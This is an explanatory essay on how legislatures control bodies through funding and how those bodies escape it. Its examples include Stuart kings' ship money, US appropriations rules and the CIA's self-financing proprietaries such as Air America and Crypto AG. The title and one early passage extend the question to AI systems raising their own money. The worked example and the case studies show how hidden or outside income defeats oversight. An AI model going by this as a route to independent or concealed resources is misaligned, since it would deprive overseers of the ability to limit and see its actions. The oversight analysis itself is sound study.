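# When an overseen body can raise its own money: the limits of control by funding, from intelligence agencies to AI systems

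## Where control by funding came from and what it assumes

The power of the purse is a legislature's power to control a public body by deciding how much money the body gets and what the money is for. Legislatures usually exercise it through appropriations, which are laws that let a public body spend a stated sum from the treasury for a stated purpose. England's Parliament won this power from the Crown in stages, with the hardest struggles in the seventeenth century. The framers of the United States Constitution included a stricter version in 1787. James Madison, one of the framers, called the power of the purse the "most complete and effectual weapon" that a constitution could give the people's representatives in *The Federalist*.

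The power depends on the public body having to ask the overseer for money. Some bodies have been self-financing, meaning that they paid for some activity with money the overseer did not grant but that they earned, were given, saved or took. English kings did so for generations, and intelligence agencies, armies, police forces and regulators have done so since. Whether an overseen body can raise its own money is now also a question for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because somebody has to pay for the computers they run on.

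### What a grant of money controls

A grant fixes how much the body can do, what it can do, and how much the overseer finds out about it.

American law explicitly limits the amount an agency may spend. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), known as the Red Book, is a handbook from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. It treats an appropriation as a ceiling on activity as well as a supply of cash, so an agency may not run a programme larger than the appropriation will pay for. Congress controls the purpose of spending by listing the activities that officials may fund, and unlisted activities get no money. Naming these activities "defines the contours of federal power", according to the National Constitution Center, a museum and education centre in Philadelphia.

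Control by funding also gives the overseer information. Many grants run for a single year, so the body has to account for the last sum and argue for the next one. A body that never has to ask for money does not have to justify itself in this way. An earlier volume of the Red Book, GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004), counts time limits among Congress's primary means of control because they let Congress review an agency's work at regular intervals. The Constitution also requires the government to publish accounts of all public money, a duty that Ardito (2026) discusses alongside Congress's power to shape executive action by spending or withholding money.

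### The five assumptions

Control by funding assumes that the body needs money and can get it only from the overseer. It also assumes that the overseer can see the body's spending, can hold it to conditions, and is willing to cut its funding.

How much an overseen body needs money depends on the activity. A war or a benefits programme stops without money, but a US president can veto a bill or pardon a prisoner with a signature, so budget decisions can't limit either power.

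Paying a ruler gives more influence over him when he has no other source of money. Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court justice whom the Heritage Foundation quotes, wrote that the legislature holds "all the resources" by which a chief magistrate could make himself formidable, and his argument depends on the word "all". *Constitutions and Commitment*, by the economists North and Weingast (1989), gives medieval examples of what happened when rulers found another source. Kings mostly honored their debts to their financiers because they expected to need them again, and major defaults came when a richer source appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France confiscated the Templars' wealth in similar circumstances.

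To see how agencies spend money, legislators need figures they can compare as well as access to the books. Until Congress had the GAO set common budget terms, agencies reported in what a Senate committee in 1973 called a "maze of classification schemes and systems", and members struggled to compare one agency's figures with another's.

Conditions on funding need someone to enforce them, and some fail in court or in practice. In 1870 Congress attached a condition to an appropriation so that people who had aided the Confederacy could not rely on a presidential pardon to recover the proceeds of their seized property. The Supreme Court refused to apply the condition in *United States v. Klein* because it intruded on the pardon power and on the courts. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff 2020), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a type of condition that fails in practice.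 Congress often provides that an agency may use certain money only with a committee's approval. Presidents of both parties, since at least Eisenhower, have told agencies that such provisions are not binding. Agencies notify the committee and seriously consider its view, but they regard the decision as their own.

Control by funding also assumes that the overseer is willing to use it. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes the American system as built on the expectation that Congress has the tools to enforce its power and will use them, so courts hardly need to step in. The law professor David Super argues in *The Power of the Purse IV* (2026) that control over federal money has moved sharply from Congress to the President during Donald Trump's second term. A legislature may also hold back for reasons other than weakness. For example, cutting an army's pay in wartime hurts soldiers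 whom the legislature wants to protect.

The assumptions depend on one another. A body with its own money can refuse a grant whose conditions it dislikes, and it can more easily hide how it spends money the overseer never handled.

### A worked example

Suppose a body has a grant of 100 and outside income of 30, and the overseer cuts the grant by 40. Spending falls from 130 to 90, or by 31%. Without the outside income, it would fall from 100 to 60, or by 40%. In general, with a grant *G*, outside income *X* and a cut *C*, the share of spending lost is *C* / (*G* + *X*). If the overseer ends the grant altogether, the share lost reaches its maximum of *G* / (*G* + *X*).

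| Outside income | Spending before | Spending after a cut of 40 | Share lost | Share lost if the whole grant goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40% | 100% |
| 30 | 130 | 90 | 31% | 77% |
| 100 | 200 | 160 | 20% | 50% |
| 150 | 250 | 210 | 16% | 40% |
| 300 | 400 | 360 | 10% | 25% |

If a body's only income is a grant of 100, the overseer can reduce its income by 40% by cutting the grant by 40. If the body also raises 150 from outside, the overseer has to withdraw the entire grant to cause the same percentage loss. If it raises more than 150, even withdrawing the entire grant reduces its income by less than 40%.

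These figures assume that outside income stays constant, which favors the overseer. If the body with 30 in outside income responds to the cut by raising another 20, its spending falls only from 130 to 110, or about 15%.

The percentages also understate how much control the overseer loses over what the body spends money on. If the overseer forbids an activity that costs 25, the body can pay for it out of its own 30 and charge its permitted work to the grant. Even if the overseer withdraws all 100, the forbidden activity can continue. The overseer has to extend the ban to the outside money or rely on the body preferring to drop the activity rather than lose the grant.

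Secrecy causes a separate harm. To bring total spending down to 60, an overseer that knows about the 30 can cut the grant by 70 instead of 40. An overseer that does not know cuts by 40 and believes the body has 60 left, when it has 90. Even a small hidden sum can matter. A secret 5 on top of a grant of 100 is less than 5% of spending, but it can pay for an operation that the overseer has forbidden or never heard of. The body does not have to request that money, so the overseer has no chance to refuse it.

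### How the Stuart kings found other money

People in early seventeenth-century England expected the king to "live on his own", paying for government from his lands and customary dues. Parliament's influence came mainly from voting taxes for exceptional needs, especially wars. But according to North and Weingast, James I took in about £450,000 in 1617 and spent £486,000. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the Crown's lands, James sold another quarter, and his son Charles I sold the rest. Each sale reduced the Crown's income in later years.

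So the kings raised money in other ways. They sold titles and monopolies in established trades such as soap and starch. James offered baronetcies at £1,095 and promised to limit the number, but he broke the promise, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The kings also used threats to get loans, which they repaid late. Lenders who put up about £96,000 for one year in 1617 waited until 1628 for their principal. Parliament outlawed most such monopolies in 1624, but the Crown found ways round the statute. North and Weingast think it could do so in practice because it did not depend on Parliament for revenue.

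Parliament offered money, but on terms that the kings refused, such as an end to new monopolies. North and Weingast conclude that by withholding funds, Parliament worsened the Crown's shortage and made it look harder for other sources. Cutting a body's funding can therefore reduce its dependence on the funder, which is what makes cuts effective.

Charles I went furthest. In 1625 the House of Commons granted him the main customs duties, tunnage and poundage, for one year only, but he kept collecting them after the year ended. He called no Parliament from 1629 to 1640, a period historians call the Personal Rule. Increased customs duties brought him close to solvency in the 1630s. His other major source of revenue was ship money, an old levy by which ports supplied the navy with ships or with cash instead. Charles revived it in 1634 and extended it to inland counties from 1635. His lawyers argued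 that it was a duty owed in an emergency, and that the king was the judge of whether an emergency existed.

Ship money raised a great deal. Gill (1990), in *Ship Money during the Personal Rule of Charles I*, traces the receipts in the running accounts of Sir William Russell, the navy's treasurer. The first three writs demanded nearly £500,000, and less than £30,000 of that was still unpaid by October 1637. The next writ demanded about £196,000, when total government spending was roughly £1 million a year. Some historians have read the high rate of payment as consent. Gill doubts this because the Privy Council, the king's governing council, had to press the sheriffs week after week, and the accounts show that many counties paid late.

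John Hampden, a member of Parliament and Buckinghamshire landowner, turned the levy into a test case by refusing to pay 20 shillings. According to one judge's argument, reprinted by British History Online, the Crown sent the record of unpaid sums to the Court of Exchequer in May 1637, and the court summoned Hampden to show why he should not pay. He demurred, meaning that he did not dispute the facts but denied that they created any legal duty. The court then asked all twelve of the senior judges for advice and promised to follow the majority. In *R v Hampden* the Crown won by seven to five on 12 June 1638. Gill summarises the judges as reasoning that the king's right to defend the realm was so inherent in his prerogative that even an Act of Parliament could not remove it. If so, no statute could have restored the king's dependence on Parliament for defence money.

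The Crown's victory did not speed up payment. On 30 June 1638 Russell had received £109,391 and was still waiting for £87,023, almost £30,000 more than was outstanding a year earlier. About nine-tenths of the money due under the writ came in by the spring of 1640, under constant pressure from the king and council. By then Charles faced a rebellion in Scotland. Customs and ship money could pay for a peacetime government and a fleet, but not for an army as well, so in 1640 he had to summon Parliament. Parliament abolished the levy through the *Ship Money Act 1640* and declared the Hampden judgment "utterly against the law of the land". According to the historian Michael Braddick, seven of the judges faced impeachment or the threat of it.

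After the monarchy was restored in 1660, Charles II found a foreign source of money that English taxpayers could not withhold. Under the secret Treaty of Dover of 1670, Louis XIV of France promised him subsidies. A further secret understanding in 1681 helped him dissolve the Parliament then meeting at Oxford and do without another until he died in 1685. The French payments were probably small beside his ordinary resources, which North and Weingast put at about £1.4 million in 1680. But they were more valuable because they were secret, since members of Parliament had to bargain with the king without knowing his full income.

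His brother James II needed no such arrangement. The Parliament of 1685 voted him the customs and excise for life and added further duties, and by 1688 his yearly total had reached about £1.8 million. He suspended that Parliament within months and never met another. Parliament had been generous because the Crown had recently rewritten the charters of many boroughs, the towns that elected much of the House of Commons, and so removed opponents from the electorate. Only one of the 104 members elected by the rechartered boroughs was a Whig, the party of opposition to the court. James's money was lawful and public, but he had it because the Crown had first picked an overseer that was unwilling to refuse him.

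France is the extreme case of the same mistake. Stiff notes that the Estates General, the French assembly, had granted the kings permanent revenue, and the Bourbon kings then ruled from 1614 to 1789 without convening it.

### The Bill of Rights and the bargain behind it

James II fled in the revolution of 1688, and Parliament offered the throne to William and Mary with a declaration of rights, which became the Bill of Rights of 1689. The bill makes it illegal to levy money for the Crown "by pretence of Prerogative" without a grant from Parliament, or "for longer time, or in other manner" than Parliament has granted. Each prohibition was a response to something a king had done. Charles I had levied ship money without a grant and had collected the customs for longer than the year he was given. Parliament accused James of breaking the same rule.

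The clause is narrower than its reputation suggests. It bans levying money, so it would not have covered Louis XIV's subsidies, which involved no levy on anyone in England. It also does not stop Parliament from granting a king too much money for too long, as Parliament did in 1685.

In North and Weingast's account, Parliament limited the Crown's independent revenue after 1688, gained a veto over expenditure, and soon won the right to audit government spending for the first time. In return, its members agreed to fund the government properly. Yearly spending rose from about £1.8 million in 1688 to £7.9 million in 1697, and government debt from about £1 million to nearly £17 million, because lenders now trusted promises that the king could not revoke alone. William III wanted a war with France and could have one only on these terms. The Crown accepted dependence on Parliament because it brought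 in more money. North and Weingast admit that they tell the story from the winners' side, and the war accounts for much of the immediate rise in spending, but the sequence fits their argument that a legislature supplying enough money removes much of the motive to look for more elsewhere.

The Crown kept some financial independence because Parliament went on granting certain revenues for a monarch's whole life, as it did for Queen Anne in 1702. The economic historian Paul Einzig, whom Stiff cites, argued that the Hanoverian kings used such money to influence members of Parliament, who were supposed to control the Crown. In 2024 the US Supreme Court read the history of these lifetime grants as allowing standing funds for a regulator.

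### How the United States closed the same routes

The framers went further than the English settlement. The Appropriations Clause of the Constitution provides that "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury" except under appropriations made by law. On the usual reading, this gives Congress alone access to the purse, though, as Stiff points out, a constitution could have let the president and legislature each raise and spend money separately. In *Congress' Power of the Purse* (1988), the legal scholar Kate Stith drew from the clause a general principle that all spending from public funds requires an appropriation. Sidak, in *The President's Power of the Purse* (1989), objected that this would let Congress stop a president from doing what the Constitution commands. He argued for an implied presidential power to incur claims on the Treasury, to the minimum extent that constitutional duties require.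 The dispute is sharpest where Congress grants no money for such a duty. Congress's statutes for ordinary agencies follow Stith's principle.

The Supreme Court has held, however, that the clause does not apply to money until it is deposited in the Treasury. For sixty years no general law required officials to deposit the money they collected. In 1845 import duties yielded $30,892,000, of which the collectors handed over $26,326,000. They kept the other 15% for expenses and other payments, a sum equal to more than a tenth of federal revenue in a typical year.

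Congress responded in 1849 with the miscellaneous receipts rule, which requires US agencies to pass the money they receive to the Treasury, where it can be spent only under a new appropriation. Under the current text, section 3302(b) in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2022), any official who receives money for the government must deposit it "as soon as practicable without deduction for any charge or claim". The usual limit is three days, and an official who breaks the rule may lose the post. The ban on deductions is meant to prevent the customs collectors' old habit of taking money out before depositing the rest.

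Agencies have sometimes tried to benefit from money without holding it. In 2017 the GAO found that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a market regulator, had broken the rule by arranging for landlords to pay the commission's debts. In 2006 it reached a similar finding about the Department of Energy, which had transferred uranium to a company to sell and controlled the proceeds. In both cases the GAO based its finding on whose bills the money paid rather than on who held it.

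These findings rest on the ban on augmentation, which means adding outside money to an appropriation without the legislature's permission. No statute contains the ban in those words, but the GAO derives it from the deposit rule, a statute that confines appropriations to their stated purposes, and a criminal law against paying federal officials' salaries from outside the government. The reasoning is the same as in the worked example. If Congress grants 100, it has decided on 100 worth of activity, and an agency that adds 30 has overruled that decision.

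Donated services are harder to classify than donated money. In a 1940 decision, the GAO treated a cash donation to an agency as augmentation but dealt with donated services under separate rules. The GAO concedes in its handbook that the distinction makes little economic sense, since a person is as well off when a friend washes their car for free as when the friend gives them the price of a car wash. A ban on accepting most voluntary services closes much of the gap left by treating the two differently.

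That ban is part of the Antideficiency Act, a set of provisions that began in 1870. The Act was a response to a tactic that let agencies escape control even when all their money came from Congress. An agency would spend its year's money in a few months and then ask for more, and Congress usually paid because the service would otherwise close. This was called a "coercive deficiency". In 1905 members complained that the Navy had used up an appropriation in under six months, partly by spending $500,000 on gun sights without authority. "We must pay or stop the running of the government," one of them said.

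The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than an appropriation makes available, or to commit the government before an appropriation exists, unless another law allows it. Officials who break it face discipline up to dismissal, and those who do so knowingly and willfully face up to a $5,000 fine and two years in prison. As of 2006, the GAO knew of no one who had ever been prosecuted under it. At least one official has been demoted, and agencies must report violations to the President and Congress, so the Act probably deters officials more through embarrassment and the risk to their careers than through the threat of prosecution.

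Congress can make exceptions to any of these restrictions by statute, and it often has. It lets some agencies keep gifts and others spend the fees they charge. The Justice Department may spend the proceeds of property it confiscates on specified costs, including enforcement.

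## How the CIA's companies earned and kept money, 1949 to 1975

In the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, Congress gave the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) one of its broadest exceptions to the ordinary rules on government spending. Over the next 25 years, the CIA used this exception to own an airline, a group of insurance companies and many smaller businesses. It called them proprietaries, meaning companies that appeared to be private but that the agency secretly owned.

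Some proprietaries had paying customers, and critics feared that their profits gave the CIA a "back door" for funding covert operations without asking Congress. A select committee of the U.S. Senate investigated and reported in April 1976. Its main witness on the companies was Lawrence Houston, the CIA's General Counsel from 1947 to 1974. Houston had helped to set up and run the companies and had ruled on what they could lawfully do, so he knew their history well but had reasons to defend it.

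### The Director's certificate

Section 8(a) of the 1949 Act let the CIA spend money that it received "by appropriation or otherwise" on its functions. Section 8(b) let it do so without regard to the laws on government expenditure. For confidential, extraordinary or emergency purposes, the Director of Central Intelligence needed only to sign a certificate for the amount, which the law treated as a sufficient voucher. Other agencies had to be ready to show the General Accounting Office (GAO) what they had bought and under which appropriation, but the GAO did not audit the CIA.

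The CIA's lawyers read section 8 broadly. The Anti-Pinkerton Act bars the government from hiring private detective firms, but the CIA's Office of Security had arrangements with three companies that appeared to break it. In 1964 the General Counsel advised that section 8, a provision about accounting, allowed these arrangements to continue despite the ban. He warned that if one of the arrangements became public, people would allege that it broke the law, and he suggested that the agency might clear them with its oversight committees.

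Section 8(b) covers how the CIA spends money, but not what it should do with money its companies earn. To keep those earnings, the CIA needed a further argument that the miscellaneous receipts rule did not apply to them.

### Companies, shells and names on paper

Only some proprietaries did any business. The U.S. Senate committee separated operating companies, which traded, from non-operating ones, which only appeared to.

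| Type | Legal standing | Typical capital | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large operating company | Registered | Millions of dollars in the largest cases | Supplied something the CIA itself needed, such as air transport |
| Small operating company | Registered | $25,000 or less | Traded just enough to explain a CIA officer's presence in a country |
| Shell company | Registered | About $5,000 | Held bank accounts, kept books and filed tax returns |
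| "Notional" company | None | None needed | Existed as a name, a telephone listing and a bank account |

About half of all proprietaries had some form of legal registration. The rest, called notionals, had none, and their number grew by about 30% after 1967 as the CIA put more layers between itself and its officers. The operating companies had a combined net worth of about $57.3 million, but most still needed money from the CIA's budget.

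A reported profit could be part of a company's cover. One CIA company in Virginia sold guard services, document destruction and background checks to private firms, while also carrying out investigations for the agency. It never made a true profit, but it recorded a small one in its books and paid federal and state taxes on it so that competitors would take it for an ordinary business.

The companies' income came from CIA orders and subsidies, contracts with other US agencies, and private or foreign customers. Congress had already appropriated the money from the CIA and the other agencies, although not always for the use the CIA made of it. Only private and foreign customers brought in money that Congress had never voted on.

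### The 1958 ruling on profits

In January 1958 the General Counsel ruled that proprietaries' income, including profits, "need not be considered miscellaneous receipts", so the companies could keep it and use it for proper corporate purposes. He reaffirmed the opinion in July 1965. If he had ruled the other way, the CIA would have had to deposit the earnings in the Treasury, and spending them would have augmented its appropriation.

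The CIA's legal case for letting its companies live on their earnings rested on a comparison with government corporations, which are businesses that Congress sets up by statute. Under the Government Corporations Control Act of 1945, Congress acts on these corporations' yearly budgets, but section 104 does not prevent them from financing their activities in ways that existing law already allows. The Senate Banking and Currency Committee explained in 1945 that a corporation with its own means of financing could carry on even when Congress took no action on its budget, unless another law required Congress to authorize its spending. The CIA argued that the corporations it created should face no stricter rule.

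There was also a practical case for letting the companies keep their revenue. An airline needs its revenue to buy fuel and pay its crews. If it handed all of it to the Treasury, it would soon stop flying, and Treasury officials would learn who owned it. Houston made a similar point about the insurance companies, arguing that outsiders would suspect an insurer that held no investments.

The comparison with government corporations is weak, though, when it comes to legislative control. Congress knows that a government corporation exists because Congress created it, and it can write into the founding statute how the corporation may use its profits. The CIA's companies had no founding statute. The U.S. Senate committee accepted that section 8(b) exempted them from the 1945 Act, and that the General Counsel had nonetheless decided in 1958 to follow the Act's principles as far as possible. In effect,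 the CIA used the Act's permission to keep earnings and chose which of the Act's duties to follow. No outsider had audited the companies. The CIA maintained that its own yearly audits were as thorough as those the law requires of government corporations, but the committee found that they covered the companies' finances and not broad questions about how long a company should last or how well it worked.

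The General Counsel was also poorly placed to refuse. President Gerald Ford had appointed the Rockefeller Commission to examine the CIA's activities inside the United States, and *Internal Controls*, a chapter of its 1975 report, describes the General Counsel as both an independent adviser and a member of the management. As a manager, he came under pressure to find legal ways to do what the agency wanted. His office reviewed the plans for new proprietaries and had helped establish them.

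The ruling allowed the companies to use profits only for corporate purposes, but the CIA's handling of their spare cash weakened that limit. The CIA required a company to return any money beyond its foreseeable needs. Until 1975 the agency treated the returned money as a refund of what it had spent on the company, and sent only the excess to the Treasury. If the CIA had put $5 million into a company that later returned $6 million, it would treat $5 million as a refund and send $1 million to the Treasury. The agency sometimes moved companies' net proceeds into its Contingency Reserve, a fund for unplanned needs, and later released them for operations. Customers' payments could therefore help fund operations unrelated to the company. The new General Counsel ended this practice in February 1975.

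### Air America

The CIA's largest company began in China in 1946 as Civil Air Transport. According to *Air America, Inc* (1989), a memorandum the CIA sent to the House of Representatives, General Claire Chennault and Whiting Willauer founded the airline to carry relief supplies. It then flew for the Nationalists in the Chinese civil war and ran short of money as they lost. In September 1949 the CIA advanced the owners about $750,000 for future flights, and it had used up those flights by about January. It advanced more money in return for an option to buy the airline, which it exercised in the summer of 1950. US policy was to keep the government from competing with private firms, so the State Department consented on the understanding that the CIA would sell the business as soon as feasible, but the CIA kept it for about 25 years.

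The ownership was designed to mislead. A CIA holding company owned 40% of the shares. Chinese investors appeared to own the other 60%, but they had signed deeds of trust that gave the agency control of their shares.

At first the airline depended on a CIA subsidy, which reached about $1.2 million a year. In 1956 the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, considered whether the airline was worth keeping. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, persuaded the council to continue the subsidy. Houston told the U.S. Senate committee that the subsidy as such ended in about 1958, because the airline had started to make money. He had ruled in January 1958 that proprietaries could keep their profits.

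The reliable source of these profits was a workshop in Taiwan that maintained aircraft, mainly for the US Air Force. The commercial passenger service mostly ran at a loss. The CIA made a profit of over 40% on the Air Force contracts. A federal body, the Renegotiation Board, could reclaim excessive profits from government contractors, but in the early 1960s the CIA obtained an exemption from its reviews with the help of a letter from the Defense Department. The law exempted work done entirely overseas, so the company qualified, but the CIA wanted the exemption because the board's staff might have worked out who owned the company. The CIA then voluntarily repaid part of the profit to the Air Force.

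If the 40% was a share of the contract price, a $1 million contract moved $400,000 from the Air Force's appropriation to the CIA's airline before any repayment. Congress had voted that money for maintaining military aircraft. No money came from outside the government, so total federal spending stayed within what Congress had granted. But Congress lost control over what the money was used for, because part of a maintenance budget was helping to keep a covert airline in business.

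From the mid-1950s the CIA sought this kind of work by asking the Air Force to consider the agency's interests when awarding contracts. With enough business, Air America could keep large aircraft ready for emergencies without a subsidy from the CIA's budget. The Agency for International Development, which handled foreign aid, also paid the airline to carry rice in Laos.

CIA support did not really stop, because some of Air America's apparent sales were payments from the CIA, its owner. Between crises the airline still had to pay idle crews and maintain grounded aircraft, so the CIA set up an entity on Okinawa that looked like a military unit and paid Air America to keep a set number of cargo hours on call. Houston said this was how "we kept the subsidy going" when there was no profitable flying.

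The airline's disguise survived at least one serious test. When the Internal Revenue Service announced an audit in the mid-1950s, the CIA arranged for the inspectors to begin without knowing who owned the airline. One inspector noticed something odd and concluded that the Rockefellers' money was behind it. The head of Northwest Orient Airlines, a competitor, had learned of the CIA's interest when he chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator. In 1959 he complained to the board that the government was taking his passengers. The board sided with the CIA, and one member told him he should be glad not to have a really good competitor.

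At its peak the airline had about $50 million in assets and directly employed more than 5,600 people, and the whole group of air companies employed over 8,000. The airline's size eventually exposed its government backing. The Senate committee observed that people in Laos were bound to ask who but the US government would finance such a large operation.

Air America answered to the CIA even though it earned money. In the early 1950s the agency's operations officers and its managers argued over who should run the company. In 1963 the CIA added its own representatives to an executive committee that met with the airline's management. Houston thought control was effective from then on, but the arrangement gave Congress no say.

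Some critics suspected that the CIA's airlines carried drugs to pay for operations. The CIA's Inspector General investigated in 1972 and interviewed more than 100 people in Asia. He found no evidence that the agency had sanctioned trafficking, although opium had sometimes travelled on Air America's planes in Laos, and some of the agency's local allies were in the trade. The Senate committee also investigated and concluded that the air companies had not taken part in drug trafficking.

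### Buying Southern Air Transport to keep a contract

In April 1960 Air America began a seven-month contract to fly for the Military Air Transport Service from a base in Japan. In June the Defense Department and the Civil Aeronautics Board changed the rules to require that bidders hold a certificate as an air carrier and take part in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a pool of private aircraft that the military could call on. Air America met neither condition. Applying for the certificate would have meant public hearings, and the next contract was due to start on 1 October.

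CIA officials warned that without the contract Air America's planes and crews would be underused, and the airline needed the revenue to sustain them. They proposed buying a company that already held a certificate. Only 18 carriers of the right kind were left, out of more than 200 after the Second World War. Air America's managers chose Southern Air Transport, a Miami firm that made a modest profit flying one plane it owned and another it leased. Dulles approved the plan on 15 July, and on 5 August the CIA bought the firm and its property company for $307,506.10 from its budget for clandestine services. The agency put the shares in the name of a former member of Air America's board.

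Southern Air Transport then bid for the military work and carried it out with Air America's aircraft and staff who had moved from Air America. Air America took a share of the revenue by charging it for maintenance and ground handling. The Defense Department and the Civil Aeronautics Board had written the new rules, but both agreed to the scheme, which helped the CIA avoid the rules' effect.

In this case the CIA used appropriated money to buy a source of income, which then affected what else it bought. When the military later required its contractors to have jets, the CIA acquired Boeing 727s for the work. Houston recalled that the White House once asked for a plane and the company had one ready within twelve hours, but the operation never took place. By the late 1960s the agency had so little use for the big jets in Southeast Asia that it began disposing of them.

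The CIA sold Southern Air Transport to one of its original owners on 31 December 1973. The sale brought in $6.47 million, including the repayment of a debt to Air America and $1.2 million that an arbitrator later awarded over the resale of an aircraft. The agency had turned down another airline's offer, which was about $2 million more than the buyer's, partly because a merger with a competitor would have led to contested public hearings, and partly because accepting an offer addressed to the CIA would have breached the company's cover. The refusal suggests that money was not the agency's main aim, and the head of its Cover and Commercial Staff told the U.S. Senate committee, "I am not in the business to make money."

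### The insurance companies

The CIA's other profitable business grew out of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Four American airmen who were supposed only to train the Cuban pilots flew into the fighting and died. The CIA had to improvise payments to their families without admitting its part. Houston decided that the CIA needed a permanent way to make such payments, and in 1962 the agency acquired two insurance companies and put $4 million into them.

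The group of companies insured risks that no commercial insurer would take. It also paid pensions and death benefits to agents, most of them foreigners, who could not join a government scheme. If an agent's full pay would have attracted suspicion, the group held back part of it and invested it for him. The group kept about 60% of its investments in long-term interest-bearing securities abroad, 20% in offshore deposits at US banks, and the rest in shares and other securities.

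By the mid-1970s the companies' total assets exceeded $30 million. Only about $9 million of this was retained earnings, and another $4 million was the original capital. Much of the remaining $17 million or so was presumably money that the companies held to pay claims or owed to agents. In 1974 the companies took in over $4 million and spent nearly $2.5 million, leaving a little over $1.5 million.

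Supervision of the complex did not increase as its business grew. It began under one of the CIA's operating divisions and later moved to a special board of directors. After that it no longer counted as a "project", so it had no annual allotment of money and no annual operational review, although auditors still checked its accounts. The CIA's Inspector General examined it in 1970 and indicated in his report that Congress had never learned of its existence or extent. Houston remembered mentioning the insurance problem to the committees fairly early, but did not remember telling them that the solution was a substantial business. He denied any deliberate avoidance, saying "we just didn't get to it."

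His explanation may well be true. The insurance companies could cover their own costs, so the CIA did not have to mention them in a yearly request for money.

The companies gave covert operations limited help by buying property for them and channeling funds to some of them. But the U.S. Senate committee concluded in 1976 that neither the complex nor its profits supported other CIA projects. Both can be true if the companies passed on money that the CIA had already budgeted. However, a body that hides payments for others can also hide its own, and outsiders had no accounts they could use to check where the money came from.

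### How much the companies earned

The CIA's proprietaries had a gross income of about $1.6 billion over their history. Nearly half came from outside the CIA, but much of that came from other US agencies. The 16 largest companies made a total profit of about $50 million between 1947 and 1975, which is less than $2 million a year and about 3% of the gross income of all the proprietaries. No firm netted as much as $4 million in a year, even when the airlines were at their busiest.

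So the companies still depended on public money. The war in Southeast Asia brought orders from the Defense Department and the aid agency, and these stopped coming as the war wound down. The largest companies together lost money in 1971, 1973 and 1975, with by far the biggest loss, $2.5 million, in 1971. Congress could have deprived Air America of income by cutting its customers' budgets, if it had known that they were supporting the airline.

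Congress rarely had the means to know about the CIA's companies. Federal agencies must give the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, a schedule of income and spending for each business they run. The CIA accepted that this rule applied to it but supplied only the material that the budget office and Congress specifically asked for, so legislators could not ask about a company they had not heard of. The companies appeared in the CIA's budget only when they needed extra money from the Contingency Reserve, and even then the entry was brief. One budget listed a sum for Radio Free Europe, a station that broadcast to the Soviet bloc, without any justification. A new company that needed only a small subsidy did not appear at all. The committee noted that the rules would have required any other agency to tell Congress before starting a business.

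Checks inside the CIA did not make up for this. According to *Internal Controls*, the CIA Comptroller's staff, who compiled the budget, generally examined only activities that cost more than $30 million or employed more than 200 people. They rarely, if ever, asked whether an activity was proper. Oversight improved somewhat near the end of the period. CIA witnesses told the U.S. Senate committee that from 1973 the agency informed the appropriations committees of the companies' profits, and that the committees took these into account when granting money.

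The companies therefore gained far more secrecy from Congress than financial independence from it. Their profits were small, but the Senate committee worried that a president or Director might use them to pay for a "small-scale, high-risk covert project" outside the regular appropriation. The committee did not report finding such a project.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, earned money that Congress had not appropriated by selling cipher machines to governments around the world. The National Security Archive (2020), a research group in Washington, traces the cooperation between its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, and American intelligence to an informal understanding that he reportedly reached with the American codebreaker William Friedman in 1951. At first, controlling what the company sold cost the CIA money. Under a written agreement of 1960, the agency paid Hagelin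 $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant, and in return he withheld his most secure machines from certain countries.

In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in equal shares for 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million. The machines they then sold to many governments used codes that American and German codebreakers could read. The public learned of the joint ownership in February 2020, when the German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television published a joint investigation, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020).

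The journalists worked from leaked CIA and BND papers, including a CIA history of the operation. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the Swiss parliamentary oversight body GPDel said it had no doubt that the history was authentic, though it found the details about Switzerland often imprecise and sometimes wrong. The financial details here come from Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, whose authors advised the journalists on technical matters. The Swiss finding supports the history as a whole but does not separately confirm these figures.

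The purchase bypassed ordinary political scrutiny. The BND's modest operating budget could not cover its half of the price, and the agency was reluctant to tell West German politicians about the deal. It asked the engineering company Siemens to pay instead, but Siemens backed out in December 1969. When the BND briefed the Chancellor's intelligence coordinator, he was delighted with the plan and raised the money.

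Crypto AG's sales more than tripled between 1970 and 1975. A costly machine that few customers wanted pushed it into losses later in the decade, but by about 1980 it had a cash reserve of at least $20 million, nearly three times what the two services had paid for the company. Crypto Museum reports that the BND spent much of its share on other operations. This was the "back door" that critics had suspected at Air America, except that Crypto AG's income came from foreign governments instead of other US agencies.

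## Investigation and reform in the United States, 1974 to 1980

Congress first put conditions on the CIA's covert spending in December 1974, and over the next six years it set up permanent oversight of the intelligence agencies. The CIA's own lawyers also changed what the agency could do with money from its companies. These reforms mostly helped Congress see what the CIA was doing and did less about money that never passed through an appropriation.

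The Senate select committee that investigated the companies took its usual name, the Church Committee, from its chairman, Senator Frank Church of Idaho.

### What Congress could see before 1974

Small subcommittees of the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees in each house oversaw the CIA. According to the Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), they were never very active. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee met 26 times between 1966 and 1975, but not at all in 1971 and only once each in 1972 and 1973. The subcommittees usually had at most one professional staff member, and a chairman often dealt with the Director of Central Intelligence alone. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, one of the overseers, told the Senate in 1956 that the CIA was willing to talk, but that members like himself would rather not know some things.

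A few members of the appropriations subcommittees set the CIA's budget and hid it in other departments' appropriations. The budget office later transferred the money to the CIA. Most members of Congress therefore voted for the CIA's money without knowing the amount or which appropriations contained it. Representative Ed Koch recalled asking Richard Helms, then the Director, whether it might be under Social Security. Helms said the CIA had not tried that yet, but it was "not a bad idea." The CIA also spent about 70% more than its appropriation, because other agencies advanced or transferred money to it, often for work it did as their contractor. The budget office and the relevant committees approved these transfers.

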